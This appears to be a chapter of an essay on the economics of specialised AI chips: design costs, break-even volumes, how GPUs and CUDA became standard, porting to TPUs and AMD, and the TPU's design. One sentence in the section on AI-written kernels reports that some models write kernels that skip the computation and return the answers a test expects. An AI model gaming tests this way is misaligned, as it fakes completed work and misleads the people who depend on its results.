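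In attention, the chip multiplies a new token's numbers by the stored record of every earlier token and uses the results to decide how much to take from each. If a text has 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention reads 100,000 records in every layer for each new token. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model that first selects a limited number of earlier tokens and attends only to those. If it selects 2,000, the chip reads 2 per cent as many records, but they are scattered through memory, so a chip built to read memory in one long sweep gains much less than it would if the time fell in proportion to the reads. Xu and colleagues add that when an ASIC does not support a new variant of attention, it has to send that step back to the host computer, which takes extra time and energy.

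Mixture-of-experts models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. Their weights include many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, has about 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for any one token. A GPU keeps the rest in ordinary memory until they are needed. In Taalas's method every weight has its own multiplier, so about 96 per cent of the multipliers would be idle for any given token. Chips designed for matrix multiplication in general are less affected, but Xu and colleagues warn that routing overloads some units while leaving others idle, and gives the chip fewer chances to reuse each weight after fetching it.

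Programmable chips can adapt to some of these changes after manufacture. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* reports a fourfold speedup on Maverick from new software on GPUs of the same generation. Eight of these GPUs generated more than 1,000 tokens a second for one user. The engineers used 8-bit floating-point numbers, merged small steps of the computation, and had a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. The baseline was NVIDIA's own earlier result, which may have been easy to beat, but the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured the final speed. The software gain would have cut a rival chip's speed lead by three-quarters without a new GPU, if that chip could not use the same software.

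Number formats have changed fastest. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 billion bytes in 16-bit form, 70 billion in 8-bit form and 35 billion in 4-bit form, so each halving lets a chip read the weights in half the time. Nvidia found that 8-bit floating point matched the accuracy of a 16-bit format on four tests of coding, mathematics and science. A format can also go out of date while a chip is still in design, as Taalas's 3-bit type did. GPUs face this problem too. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but Nvidia added it to the H100 two years later, before most users of language models wanted it.

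## Design cost and the number of chips that must be sold

A chip whose algorithm stays in use still has to earn back the one-time cost of its design, which engineers call non-recurring engineering cost.

### What the money pays for

Engineers first write the chip's logic in a programming language for circuits. They then verify it by simulating as many situations as they can, because they can't fix a faulty circuit after the factory has made it. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites estimates that verification often takes more than half of the total budget. Next, engineers lay out the transistors and wires, and the factory makes masks, the stencils it uses to print each layer of the chip.

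Engineers call sending the finished layout to the factory "taping out". Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars and the usual wait for chips at about six months. If the first chips do not work, the company has to find the fault and tape out again, while the chip loses more of its speed lead. The company also needs software that lets customers run their networks on the chip.

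*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the cost of these steps for several chips, including one for neural networks. The table breaks down the cost, calculated from the paper's inputs, in thousands of dollars at 2016 prices. The two columns are named after manufacturing processes, and the smaller number is the newer process, which has smaller transistors.

| Part of the cost | 40 nm | 16 nm |
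|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1,250 | 5,700 |
| Writing and testing the logic, with design software | 578 | 578 |
| Layout, with design software | 493 | 1,005 |
| Ready-made circuits licensed from other firms | 650 | 1,050 |
| Package design | 105 | 105 |
| Circuit board and system software | 179 | 179 |
| Total | 3,255 | 8,617 |

The totals are within $4,000 of the published ones. Masks account for 38 per cent of the cost on the older process and 66 per cent on the newer one. The chip is cheap because it consists of one small block copied many times, and the model assumes a team can write and test that block in 30 person-months. The model also includes only nine person-months for system software, which is far too little for a chip that outside customers would program.

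Estimates for newer chips are much higher and vary widely. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) extends the same model to a language-model chip on a 7 nm process and estimates a cost of about $35 million. *NoP Generator* (2026) prices a processor like the one in Nvidia's A100, assembled from several smaller pieces of silicon. The cheapest design for a run of 10,000 has a one-time cost of $51 million and a manufacturing cost of $1,800 a copy, while the cheapest for a run of 100 million has a one-time cost of $174 million and a manufacturing cost of $1,707 a copy. The second design saves only $93 a copy, so its total cost falls below the first's only after about 1.3 million copies.

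Industry figures are higher still. Krishna and his co-authors write that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million, though their company, Verkor, builds AI agents for chip design and benefits if people think the work is expensive. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* cites a Reuters report in which unnamed experts put one version of an AI chip at up to $500 million and said the supporting software and hardware could double that. *Academia x Industry* (2026) cites a consultancy's 2023 estimate of $725 million for a 2 nm chip. Synopsys (2026), which sells chip-design software, also takes its cost estimates from a consultancy, so there may be few independent estimates.

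The academic models probably underestimate the cost, because they assume a known design and leave out most of the software and the false starts. The industry figures probably describe large teams designing a complicated chip from scratch. A small company can spend much less, as Taalas did with its $30 million chip for a single model. For a programmable chip on a recent process, a plausible range is $100 million to $500 million, not including software for outside customers.

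### How many chips cover the cost

*Mozart* (2025), a paper on building chips from ready-made parts, gives the cost of each chip as

C + F/N

Here F is the one-time cost, N is the number of chips made, and C is what each chip costs once the design is finished. If the rival charges P for the same amount of work, the special chip breaks even when C + F/N equals P. Rearranging gives

N = F / (P − C)

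The number of chips a company must make to break even is the fixed cost divided by the saving on each chip. With a fixed cost of $200 million, an all-in cost of $10,000 per chip and a rival price of $30,000 for the same work, the saving is $20,000 and the company needs to make 10,000 chips. If the rival's price halves to $15,000, the saving falls to $5,000 and the company needs to make 40,000 chips, four times as many.

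| Chips made | Fixed cost per chip | Full cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 40,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $200 | $10,200 |

Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025. If that rate continues, a rival's price for the same work will drop from $30,000 to $15,000 in 21 months and to $10,000 in 33. A company that took three years to design its chip would then have no saving left at launch and could not break even at any volume.

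*How Broadcom Ends Nvidia's GPU Monopoly* (2026), published by the investor website Trefis, estimates that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs $30,000 to $40,000 and that Google pays about $12,000 for each TPU. At those prices, a $500 million design would break even at roughly 18,000 to 28,000 TPUs if each replaced one GPU, or roughly 62,500 to 167,000 if Google needed two TPUs to replace a GPU. Cloud companies can reach such volumes. Amazon, for example, has shipped more than a million of its own custom chips, according to AI News.

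A company that uses its own chips can weigh a new chip's fixed cost against the savings on its whole computing bill. If the work costs B on existing machines and B/g on the new chip, the company saves B × (1 − 1/g). Khazraee and his co-authors offer a "two-for-two rule", under which a special-purpose chip at least breaks even if B is more than twice the fixed cost and g is more than 2. At exactly those values, the saving equals the fixed cost.

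*Chiplet Cloud* applies similar reasoning to ChatGPT, using an estimate of $255 million a year for running it on GPUs. It concludes that a $35 million design cost would be justified if the chip cut the cost per token by a factor of only 1.14. The formula above gives 1.16. A higher design cost changes the result more, since a chip that cost $500 million to design and served for three years would have to cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.9.

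### When the rival keeps improving

The break-even formula uses one price for the rival. Thompson and Spanuth built a model in which the rival improves throughout the special chip's life. A customer can buy one special chip and keep it, or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose chips, each replaced after m years. Call the time that this money lasts T years. The special chip is the better choice if it does more work over the whole of that time, which happens when

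S ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

S is the special chip's speed-up on the day of purchase, and r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement of the general-purpose series. The right-hand side is the average speed of that series over the T years, relative to its speed at the start.

The number of chips made, N, affects T:

T = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

κ is the cost of manufacturing either kind of chip. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a general-purpose chip carries a share of fixed cost equal to its manufacturing cost, so it costs 2κ, while the special chip costs κ + F/N. They set m at 4 years, κ at $50 and F at $30 million. If the company makes 83,000 special chips, each costs $411 against $100 for a general-purpose chip, so the same money would buy enough general-purpose chips to last 16.5 years. At 48 per cent improvement a year, their average speed over those years is 100 times the starting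 speed, so the special chip must be 100 times as fast as the first general-purpose chip to be worth buying.

The table gives their break-even volumes for the rates at which CPU performance per dollar improved from 2000 to 2004 and from 2008 to 2013. The second formula gives the number of years that each volume implies.

| Speed-up | Chips needed, rival improves 48% a year | Years of use implied | Chips needed, rival improves 8% a year | Years of use implied |
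|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 81,000 | 17 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 100 | 83,000 | 16.5 | 15,000 | 82 |

A serious weakness of the model is that its lower volumes depend on unrealistically long processor lifetimes, such as the 82 years in the last column. The lifetimes are this long because the model lets the customer use only one general-purpose chip at a time. That is reasonable for a desktop computer, Thompson and Spanuth's base case, but a data centre can buy 20 chips at once and divide the work among them.

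Suppose instead that the customer replaces both kinds of chip every four years and can buy as many as it likes. The special chip is then the better buy if its speed-up is greater than the ratio of its price to its rival's, which requires sales of more than N = F / (κ(2S − 1)) chips. With the same inputs, this threshold is 200,000 chips for a twofold speed-up, about 32,000 for a tenfold one and about 3,000 for a hundredfold one. The rival's rate of progress now matters only because it reduces S before launch.

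Thompson and Spanuth's inputs are also out of date. *CATCH* (2025) gives a cost of $0.29 per square millimetre for a 3 nm process, so $50 buys about 170 square millimetres of silicon. The largest AI chips cover around 800 and also need expensive memory and packaging. *NoP Generator* gives a manufacturing cost of about $1,750, or 35 times as much. But fixed costs have also risen, and the two costs affect the volumes only through their ratio, F/κ. Thompson and Spanuth's inputs give a ratio of 600,000. A fixed cost of $200 million and a manufacturing cost of $1,750 give about 114,000, which cuts every volume in the table to about a fifth. With a fixed cost of $500 million, the volumes are about half those in the table.

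AI chips' performance per dollar has lately improved at almost the same rate as in the model's fast case. With the updated inputs, the maker of a chip twice as fast as its rival would need to sell about 190,000 units if the chip cost $200 million to design, or 480,000 if it cost $500 million. Those volumes imply a working life of just over three years, which is realistic.

The model also assumes that both makers charge the same markup. Nvidia sells its GPUs for many times what they cost to make, so the model underrates a special-purpose chip that a company builds for its own use.

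Having to rewrite software further increases the number of chips that must be sold. Thompson and Spanuth assume $11 per line of code, so rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, and rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. This cost can also protect a special chip that already has customers, because they would have to pay again to move their code off it.

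### How games paid for the GPU

General-purpose chips have fixed costs too, often larger ones, but their makers can spread them over many markets. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel chose to build a general processor that software could turn into a calculator. It finished the chip, the 4004, in 1971, and could sell the same design for use in other products. Ceze and colleagues say that combining markets in this way paid for the expensive processor designs of the following decades.

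*The Hardware Lottery* traces the GPU to the 1970s, when it was a specialized chip designed for games and animation. Ceze and colleagues name video games among the few markets large enough to pay for a specialized chip. Almost every computer came to include a GPU because computers need to draw images on a screen. By the time researchers tried neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s, people buying them for graphics had already paid for the design.

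Suppose a chip costs $200 million to design. Spread over 10 million gaming cards, that is $20 a card, but over 10,000 neural chips it is $20,000 a chip. A researcher could therefore buy a gaming card, which is a fast parallel processor, at a price that no maker of neural chips could match on a small run. The neural chips of the 1990s had no mass market over which to spread their design cost.

Other users then added to the GPU's sales. According to Nvidia's own figures, which Thompson and Spanuth reprint, GPUs simulated plasma 5 times as fast as CPUs and seismic waves 18 times as fast, and ran one program that models molecules 34 times as fast. None of these fields would have needed enough chips to pay for a design of its own.

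Nvidia no longer relies on games to pay for chip design. Data centres now bring in more than nine-tenths of its revenue, and even a $1 billion design cost would be less than 1 per cent of one recent quarter's data-centre sales. A company selling 10,000 chips would have to recover $100,000 on each to pay for the same design.

### Cheaper ways to design a chip

Designers can cut the fixed cost by using an older manufacturing process. Khazraee and his co-authors compared neural chips made on three processes with a server built around Nvidia's Tesla K20X GPU, counting equipment, power and the building. Per operation, the GPU server cost 175 times as much as the 40 nm chip, 397 times as much as the 28 nm chip and 989 times as much as the 16 nm chip. The 40 nm chip, made on the oldest process, therefore already cut the cost by more than 99 per cent. On their figures, the 28 nm design recovers its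 extra $1 million only if the same work would cost more than about $330 million on GPUs. For the 16 nm design, the threshold is about $2.9 billion.

This advice depends on the special-purpose chip having an enormous lead over the GPU. The K20X dates from 2012 and did the test network's arithmetic very inefficiently. If the GPU had been 100 times as cheap per operation, the 40 nm chip would have been only 1.75 times as cheap as the GPU. A maker competing with a good GPU usually has to pay for a newer process.

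AI could lower the cost of engineering. In March 2026, Krishna and his co-authors reported that their AI agent had designed a small CPU in 12 hours from a 219-word description, taking it from the logic to a finished layout. The CPU's benchmark score was similar to that of a low-end laptop processor from 2011, and designing a neural network chip is a far larger job. OpenAI says that it and Broadcom took Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI chip, from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly by using OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not give a cost in that account, but nine months of a large team's work is much cheaper than three years.

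Cheaper engineering would most help companies that make few chips. A $100 million reduction in design cost saves $10,000 a chip for a company that makes 10,000 chips, but only $100 a chip for one that makes a million. The factory would still charge for masks and each test batch.

### FPGAs as a way round the design cost

An FPGA buyer avoids most of these payments. The maker has already paid for the masks and sells the same chip to customers in many industries, who load their own logic onto it. In the 16 nm example, the buyer would not pay for masks, layout, package design or most of the licensed circuits, but would still pay about $0.76 million of the $8.6 million to write and test the logic and build the system. Mistakes would also cost less because engineers can correct the logic after delivery, and they can change it when the algorithm changes.

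FPGAs are slower, so the buyer pays more for each unit of work. If the FPGA cost $1,000 more per copy for the same work, the custom chip would recover its extra $7.9 million after 7,900 copies. The FPGA is therefore the better choice for short production runs.

Omondi and Rajapakse (2006), in *FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, blamed the failure of earlier neural computers largely on their use of custom chips. They judged that custom-chip technology had never become developed or competitive enough in such niche uses to justify large-scale adoption. The FPGAs of the 1980s and early 1990s were too small and slow to replace custom chips, but Omondi and Rajapakse thought newer FPGAs made neural computers much more practical.

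In their own experiment four years earlier, Omondi and Rajapakse put a small network for separating mixed signals on a Xilinx FPGA with about 20,000 logic blocks. Two of the stages in each artificial neuron took up a total of 686 blocks, so the chip had room for fewer than 30 neurons built this way.

FPGAs later grew large enough for real work, and Microsoft installed them in its data centres to handle search requests and network traffic. Xu and colleagues find that FPGAs can be energy-efficient when data flows straight through a chain of circuits without going out to memory, and when the network can use unusual number formats. They also work well where a chip must connect directly to special equipment. They are less suited to large language models, because these models read so much from outside memory. FPGAs did not become the usual hardware for neural networks. FPGA and GPU buyers both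 avoid the cost of masks, but only the FPGA buyer has to pay engineers to design a circuit.

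## Ease of programming and how GPUs became the standard

The buyer of any chip needs software, and an FPGA buyer also has to pay for a circuit design. The software must include a compiler, which translates a program into the chip's own instructions, and a library of tuned routines for common steps such as matrix multiplication. Engineers also need a debugger to find errors and a profiler to measure where a program spends its time. Most people write neural networks in a framework, usually PyTorch, so the chip must work with that too. It also helps if many other people use the chip, because they will have run into the same faults and posted fixes.

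The maker of a new kind of chip starts without the software that GPUs already have. PyTorch has hundreds of basic operations, and a model cannot run if the chip doesn't support one that it uses. If a chip supported 99 per cent of the operations and each model used a random selection of them, a model with 60 different operations would have only about a 55 per cent chance of running. Real models share most of their operations, so their chances are better, but a few missing operations can still prevent many models from running.

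A company with an established chip has a large advantage, because its next version runs the same programs faster and other people keep improving the libraries. Adaptive Solutions, whose C tools for CNAPS were weak and late, never reached that position. Researchers of the time had little neural-network software. According to *The Hardware Lottery*, LISP and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, suited logic, so most people who worked on neural networks wrote in low-level languages such as C++. Better tools arrived in the 2000s, including Torch, the ancestor of PyTorch.

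### Neural networks disguised as graphics

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that dedicated hardware for machine learning "most often ends up in disaster". They called it expensive, unreliable, poorly documented, short of libraries and obsolete within a few years. One of the three had seen or taken part in several such failures, with analog chips, FPGAs and parallel computers. They proposed using graphics cards instead, with high-end models costing $200 to $500.

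GPU makers had recently made part of the drawing process programmable. Programmers could write a pixel shader, a short program that the GPU ran once for each pixel of a triangle to set its colour. Steinkraus and colleagues stored their matrices as images, had the GPU draw a triangle over a rectangle of memory, and had the shader compute four numbers for each pixel instead of a colour.

Summing products was awkward because a shader could not pass a value from one pixel to the next, so it could not keep the running total that a multiply-accumulate needs. Instead, the first shader computed partial sums of four products each, and more shaders added these together in several passes. Training a network with two layers of weights took about twenty different shaders.

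They trained the network to read handwritten digits and compared two graphics cards with a 3 GHz Pentium 4. The table gives speeds relative to ordinary compiled code on the Pentium. "Intel's library" means the same Pentium running Intel's tuned matrix routines.

| Hidden units | Training, Intel's library | Training, Nvidia GPU | Running, Intel's library | Running, ATI GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
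| 600 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

On the largest network, the Nvidia card trained 3.3 times as fast as the plain code but only 1.5 times as fast as Intel's library. On the smallest network Intel's library was faster, partly because sending data to the card took too long compared with the arithmetic. The ATI card trained up to 7 times as fast as the plain code, but its 24-bit numbers lost small changes to the weights, and the finished network made about twice as many errors.

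These gains are modest, and Steinkraus and colleagues based their case as much on future GPU improvements. Each new generation of GPUs ran the code written for the last one, and the latest upgrade had doubled their program's speed. They concluded that their system ran no risk of obsolescence. Something better replaced their shaders within a few years, but they were right that new GPUs would keep speeding up existing code.

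### What CUDA changed

That replacement was CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007. Ian Buck, one of the three, had already moved to Nvidia and helped to develop it. The 2008 article *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* describes it as a minimal extension of C and C++. The programmer writes an ordinary function, called a kernel, for one thread (a single sequence of instructions) and specifies how many threads should run it. Threads are grouped in blocks of up to 512, and each thread uses its number to find its share of the data.

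For a layer with 4,096 outputs, a programmer could start 16 blocks of 256 threads and have each thread compute one output. The kernel contains the same multiply-accumulate loop that a CPU would run, so the programmer doesn't have to express the computation as drawing triangles.

The blocks have to be independent, so a small GPU can work through the 16 blocks a few at a time while a large one runs them all together, using the same compiled program. Customers who bought a bigger GPU could run their programs faster without rewriting them.

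Programming in CUDA was still demanding. Programmers had to copy data between the computer's memory and the GPU's, and a kernel could not call itself. To get the best speed, they also had to manage a small, fast memory on the chip by hand, which improved speed by about 20 per cent in one test with mostly empty matrices. The 2008 article reports speed-ups of 10 to 263 times on medical imaging and on simulations of molecules and stars, but it compares the GPU with programs running on serial CPUs, which exaggerates the GPU's advantage.

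CUDA's basic design did not restrict it to Nvidia's chips. A prototype described in the same article translated CUDA programs for ordinary multicore CPUs, where they ran well. Customers came to depend on Nvidia mainly because of the libraries and programs that they and others later built with CUDA.

### From CUDA to AlexNet

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, layered networks that learn from unlabelled data. On a GeForce GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 small cores, training ran 12 to 72 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU with a tuned matrix library. For the largest network, which had 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the CPU took more than a day. The speedup fell to about 10 times on networks that processed overlapping patches of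 an image, because these need many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones.

The largest speedup is probably due in part to a slow CPU baseline. Each example takes roughly five passes over the weights, or 225 million multiply-accumulates, so the CPU was doing at most 2.6 billion a second. A dual-core processor of that type could do about 25 billion at its peak, so better CPU code might have closed much of the gap. Even a tenfold speedup, though, would have matched the CNAPS card's best results in Photoshop, and it came from a consumer card.

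*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now called AlexNet. It had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 cards. The network did not fit in one card's 3 GB of memory, so the researchers put half on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. In that year's ImageNet contest to identify objects in photographs, its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

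GPUs were one reason for the result, along with 1.2 million labelled photographs and an activation function that, in one test, let a smaller network learn six times as fast. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size, and that they could expect better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs. They also published their code as cuda-convnet, so anyone with a suitable Nvidia card could build on it.

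The alternative was to train on many machines at once. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reports that Google's network that learned to recognize cats had a billion connections and took three days to train on 1,000 machines. Most university laboratories could buy two graphics cards, but few could borrow that many machines.

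### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Once neural networks were a large market, Nvidia built the special chips' methods into its GPUs, much as Intel had done on a small scale with MMX. The V100 of 2017 had 640 tensor cores. Each one multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the product to a third in a single step, which is 64 multiply-accumulates. Siemens's SYNAPSE-1 had worked in blocks of the same size in 1992. But Nvidia's libraries used the tensor cores, so most customers never had to program them directly.

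Tensor cores also dealt with the rounding problem that had spoiled training on the ATI card. They multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, and the training program holds a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small changes are not lost. Xu and colleagues describe this combination, called mixed precision, as a way to reduce memory traffic and increase speed while the network still learns properly.

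Later generations added more specialised features. The A100 of 2020 can skip part of the arithmetic if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The H100 added 8-bit floating point, and Blackwell added a 4-bit format, which has fewer bits than the about six that Intel achieved with ETANN. Rubin, the current generation, has circuits that compress data during the computation. Nvidia has also licensed technology from Groq, a maker of special-purpose chips.

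A GPU with specialized units may no longer count as general-purpose. Baischer, Wess and TaheriNejad (2021) observed in *Learning on Hardware* that GPUs had gained specialized fixed-point units but still needed 32-bit floating-point units to work as graphics cards. That constraint matters less now that most of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres. On 16-bit numbers, the tensor cores in Nvidia's V100 were about four times as fast as its ordinary cores, so a program that cannot use them gets about a quarter of the advertised speed.

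Nvidia's GPUs still run graphics, physical simulations and neural networks that nobody had thought of when Nvidia designed the chips. A researcher with an unusual idea can write a CUDA kernel for it, and the kernel will run, even if slowly. In that sense the GPU remains general-purpose, but it now also includes the kind of matrix circuits found in neural chips. Separate neural chips can therefore no longer count on being the only ones with such circuits.

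### What it costs to leave CUDA

A customer who leaves CUDA pays for the engineers' time and may also lose speed. Suppose ten engineers, at $300,000 each, spend a year moving a model to another chip that does the same work for 30 per cent less money. The $3 million port pays for itself within a year only if the model's annual computing bill was above $10 million. If the new software gets only half the speed the chip is capable of, the work costs 40 per cent more than before. The customer may also have to repeat the port for the next model.

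Google's TPU has long been difficult to use with PyTorch. In 2020 Google released PyTorch/XLA, which passes PyTorch programs to XLA, its compiler for TPUs. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), written on behalf of the team that built PyTorch/XLA's successor, lists the older system's faults. Users had to change their source code to mark the parts to compile, and compiling was very slow. They could not run a program one operation at a time, as PyTorch users normally do, and support for new ways of dividing work among many chips came late.

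Part of the difficulty is that these compilers prepare a program for inputs of a fixed size. Xu and colleagues explain that when input sizes vary, as prompt lengths do, the system must either recompile or pad the input. Padding a 1,100-token prompt to 2,048 tokens wastes nearly half the work.

Getting a program to run on a TPU also did not make it fast. vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models, and its developers first brought it to TPUs through PyTorch/XLA. They then raised its throughput to 3.6 times the starting level on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.1 times on the 70B version. A customer who tested the 8B model before these improvements would have seen 28 per cent of the throughput the same hardware later reached.

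The developers then rebuilt the system around JAX, the framework most closely associated with TPUs, because its software was more mature. But according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, engineers had to rebuild model code, scheduling and other features on the JAX side instead of reusing the PyTorch versions. TorchTPU, the newest system, now replaces that route, giving PyTorch users their third way to reach a TPU in six years.

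Some performance losses come from the model's design. Transformers divide attention among parallel "heads", and the size of each head is fixed before training. Ironwood, Google's v7 TPU, multiplies matrices in a grid of 256 by 256 units, so heads of size 128 or 64 fill only half or a quarter of the grid's width. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, advice from Google's developer forum, reports that such models leave at least half of the grid unused in one of the main steps of attention. Better software cannot fully make up for this, so it recommends choosing suitable head sizes when designing the model.

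### PyTorch on other chips

Google began TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 so that users would only have to change one word, "cuda" to "tpu", in the line that places a model on a chip. *TorchTPU* (2026), slides from a PyTorch conference in Paris, reports an automatic test of that aim on 4,315 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
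| Ran on both a CPU and a TPU | 2,968 | 68.8% |
| Used operations that TorchTPU lacked | 289 | 6.7% |
| Hit bugs | 19 | 0.4% |
| Failed for other reasons, such as faults in the script or the model | 1,039 | 24.1% |

The 289 models failed because of only 14 missing operations. The last row is hard to interpret, because many of those models might have failed on a GPU too. By the code's release on 20 October 2026, TorchTPU covered about 450 operations and the team had checked the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, according to Simpson.

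Simpson concedes that changing the one word does not give peak speed, because a model's shapes and operations may suit a GPU better. Google's best figures come from tuned runs. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), Google tested training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, and a run on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, used up to 52 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Zenteiq.ai, an Indian company, ran its models at more than four times its previous throughput.

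The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Ironwood with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on the larger model Qwen3.5 397B and reported strong early results for TorchTPU. Google had chosen that model to get the new software working, and has published a technical report on how its engineers optimized the model for Ironwood, using building blocks that they tune once and reuse in later models. So the comparison shows how a TPU performs after experts have optimized the model for it, and a customer with an unusual model should expect weaker results.

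In the same week that Google published TorchTPU, Amazon opened a public beta of TorchNeuron, a similar system for its Trainium chips, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

AMD's GPUs have their own software system, ROCm. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said in July 2026 that CUDA now rarely comes up in conversations with customers, because most of them work in frameworks that hide it. 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026), which reported the remark, noted that AMD is not neutral and that companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a data centre may prefer hardware they know will work.

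### Software written by AI

Frameworks hide CUDA only if somebody has written fast kernels for the other chip. Writing them has been slow work for a few experts, but AI agents can now do much of it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got another model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X GPUs in about three days, a job that had taken up to 12 months. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote almost all of the kernels without human help. According to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026), Anthropic put the result on a slide for its share offering and argued there that GPUs are becoming interchangeable.

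Twelve months is the top of the range, so the typical saving is smaller than the two figures suggest. The port also covered only prompt processing, where a GPU is easier to keep busy than when generating answers. Still, if the port in the earlier example took three days at the same daily cost, it would cost about $25,000 instead of $3 million and pay for itself within a year on a computing bill of about $80,000.

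Benchmark results are more mixed. KernelBench tests how well AI systems write GPU kernels by comparing the kernels with PyTorch's default mode, which runs one operation at a time and is fairly easy to beat. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results on one set of its tasks. Two systems, KernelSkill and STARK, wrote correct kernels for every task, with average speed-ups of 2.8 and 2.7 times. QiMeng-Kernel got 99 per cent right, but only 8 to 12 per cent of its kernels were at least twice as fast as PyTorch's. AI CUDA Engineer got 82 per cent right, with an average speed-up of 1.4 times.

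KernelBlaster had the highest average speedup, 10.2, but only 81 per cent of its kernels were correct and its geometric mean was 2.6. A few very large speedups can produce that gap between the two means. If nine kernels run 1.5 times as fast and a tenth runs 90 times as fast, the average is about 10 and the geometric mean is 2.3. Some models also write kernels that skip the computation and return the answers the test expects, so any company that uses AI-written kernels needs tests that the AI cannot anticipate.

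A faster kernel may not speed up a whole model much. *KForge* (2026) points out that systems such as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM already merge operations and choose among tuned kernels, so a new kernel has to improve on their results. Doubling the speed of a step that takes 10 per cent of the running time makes the model about 5 per cent faster.

The benchmarks include systems from 2025, and newer models are much better at programming, so I expect Anthropic's result to be closer than QiMeng-Kernel's to what large companies can now achieve.

 

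Porting to AMD is also easier than porting to a special-purpose chip. AMD's processors are GPUs that divide work into threads and blocks much as Nvidia's do, and AI models have been trained on a great deal of GPU code. A new neural chip has its own instructions and hardly any public code to learn from, though an agent can partly make up for this by reading the manual and testing its kernels on the hardware. *KForge* generated kernels for four accelerators in six programming languages and systems.

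Nvidia's customers can use the same agents. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) found that agents could tune CUDA kernels nearly as well as experts, including kernels for scientific computing, which receive less attention than those for neural networks. Making kernels easier to write therefore speeds up Nvidia's own chips, as well as making it easier for customers to switch to other chips.

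## Chips that cloud companies build for their own use

Google has designed neural chips for its own data centres since the early 2010s and has replaced them every two or three years. Google is the clearest exception to the usual explanation, because at first it did not need to persuade anyone outside the company to buy its chips.

### How Google came to build the TPU

Google's engineers began discussing GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips for the company's data centres as early as 2006, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). They decided against all three because the few programs that could use special hardware ran almost for free on the servers' spare capacity. In 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognized the speech, Google would have to double its data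 centres, which would be very expensive with ordinary CPUs.

Google started a high-priority project to build a chip for inference with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought GPUs for training. The team began with FPGAs but dropped them because they could not compete with the GPUs of the time. It then designed, checked, manufactured and installed the first TPU in 15 months. To save time, the engineers put the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers and had the server send it instructions. They also left out most energy-saving features and any special handling of zero weights.

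### How the chip works

The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, 65,536 in all. Each row of the grid carries one input and each column computes one output. Before the arithmetic starts, the chip loads one weight into each multiplier, where it stays. Inputs then enter from the left and move one multiplier to the right on every clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies the input by its weight, adds the total from the multiplier above and sends the result to the one below.

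On a grid with three rows and two columns, the small layer worked through in the first section takes four cycles:

| Cycle | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | waiting |
| 2 | 1 + (−1 × 1) = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, finished | 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 |
| 4 | free | 6 + (−1 × 3) = 3, finished |

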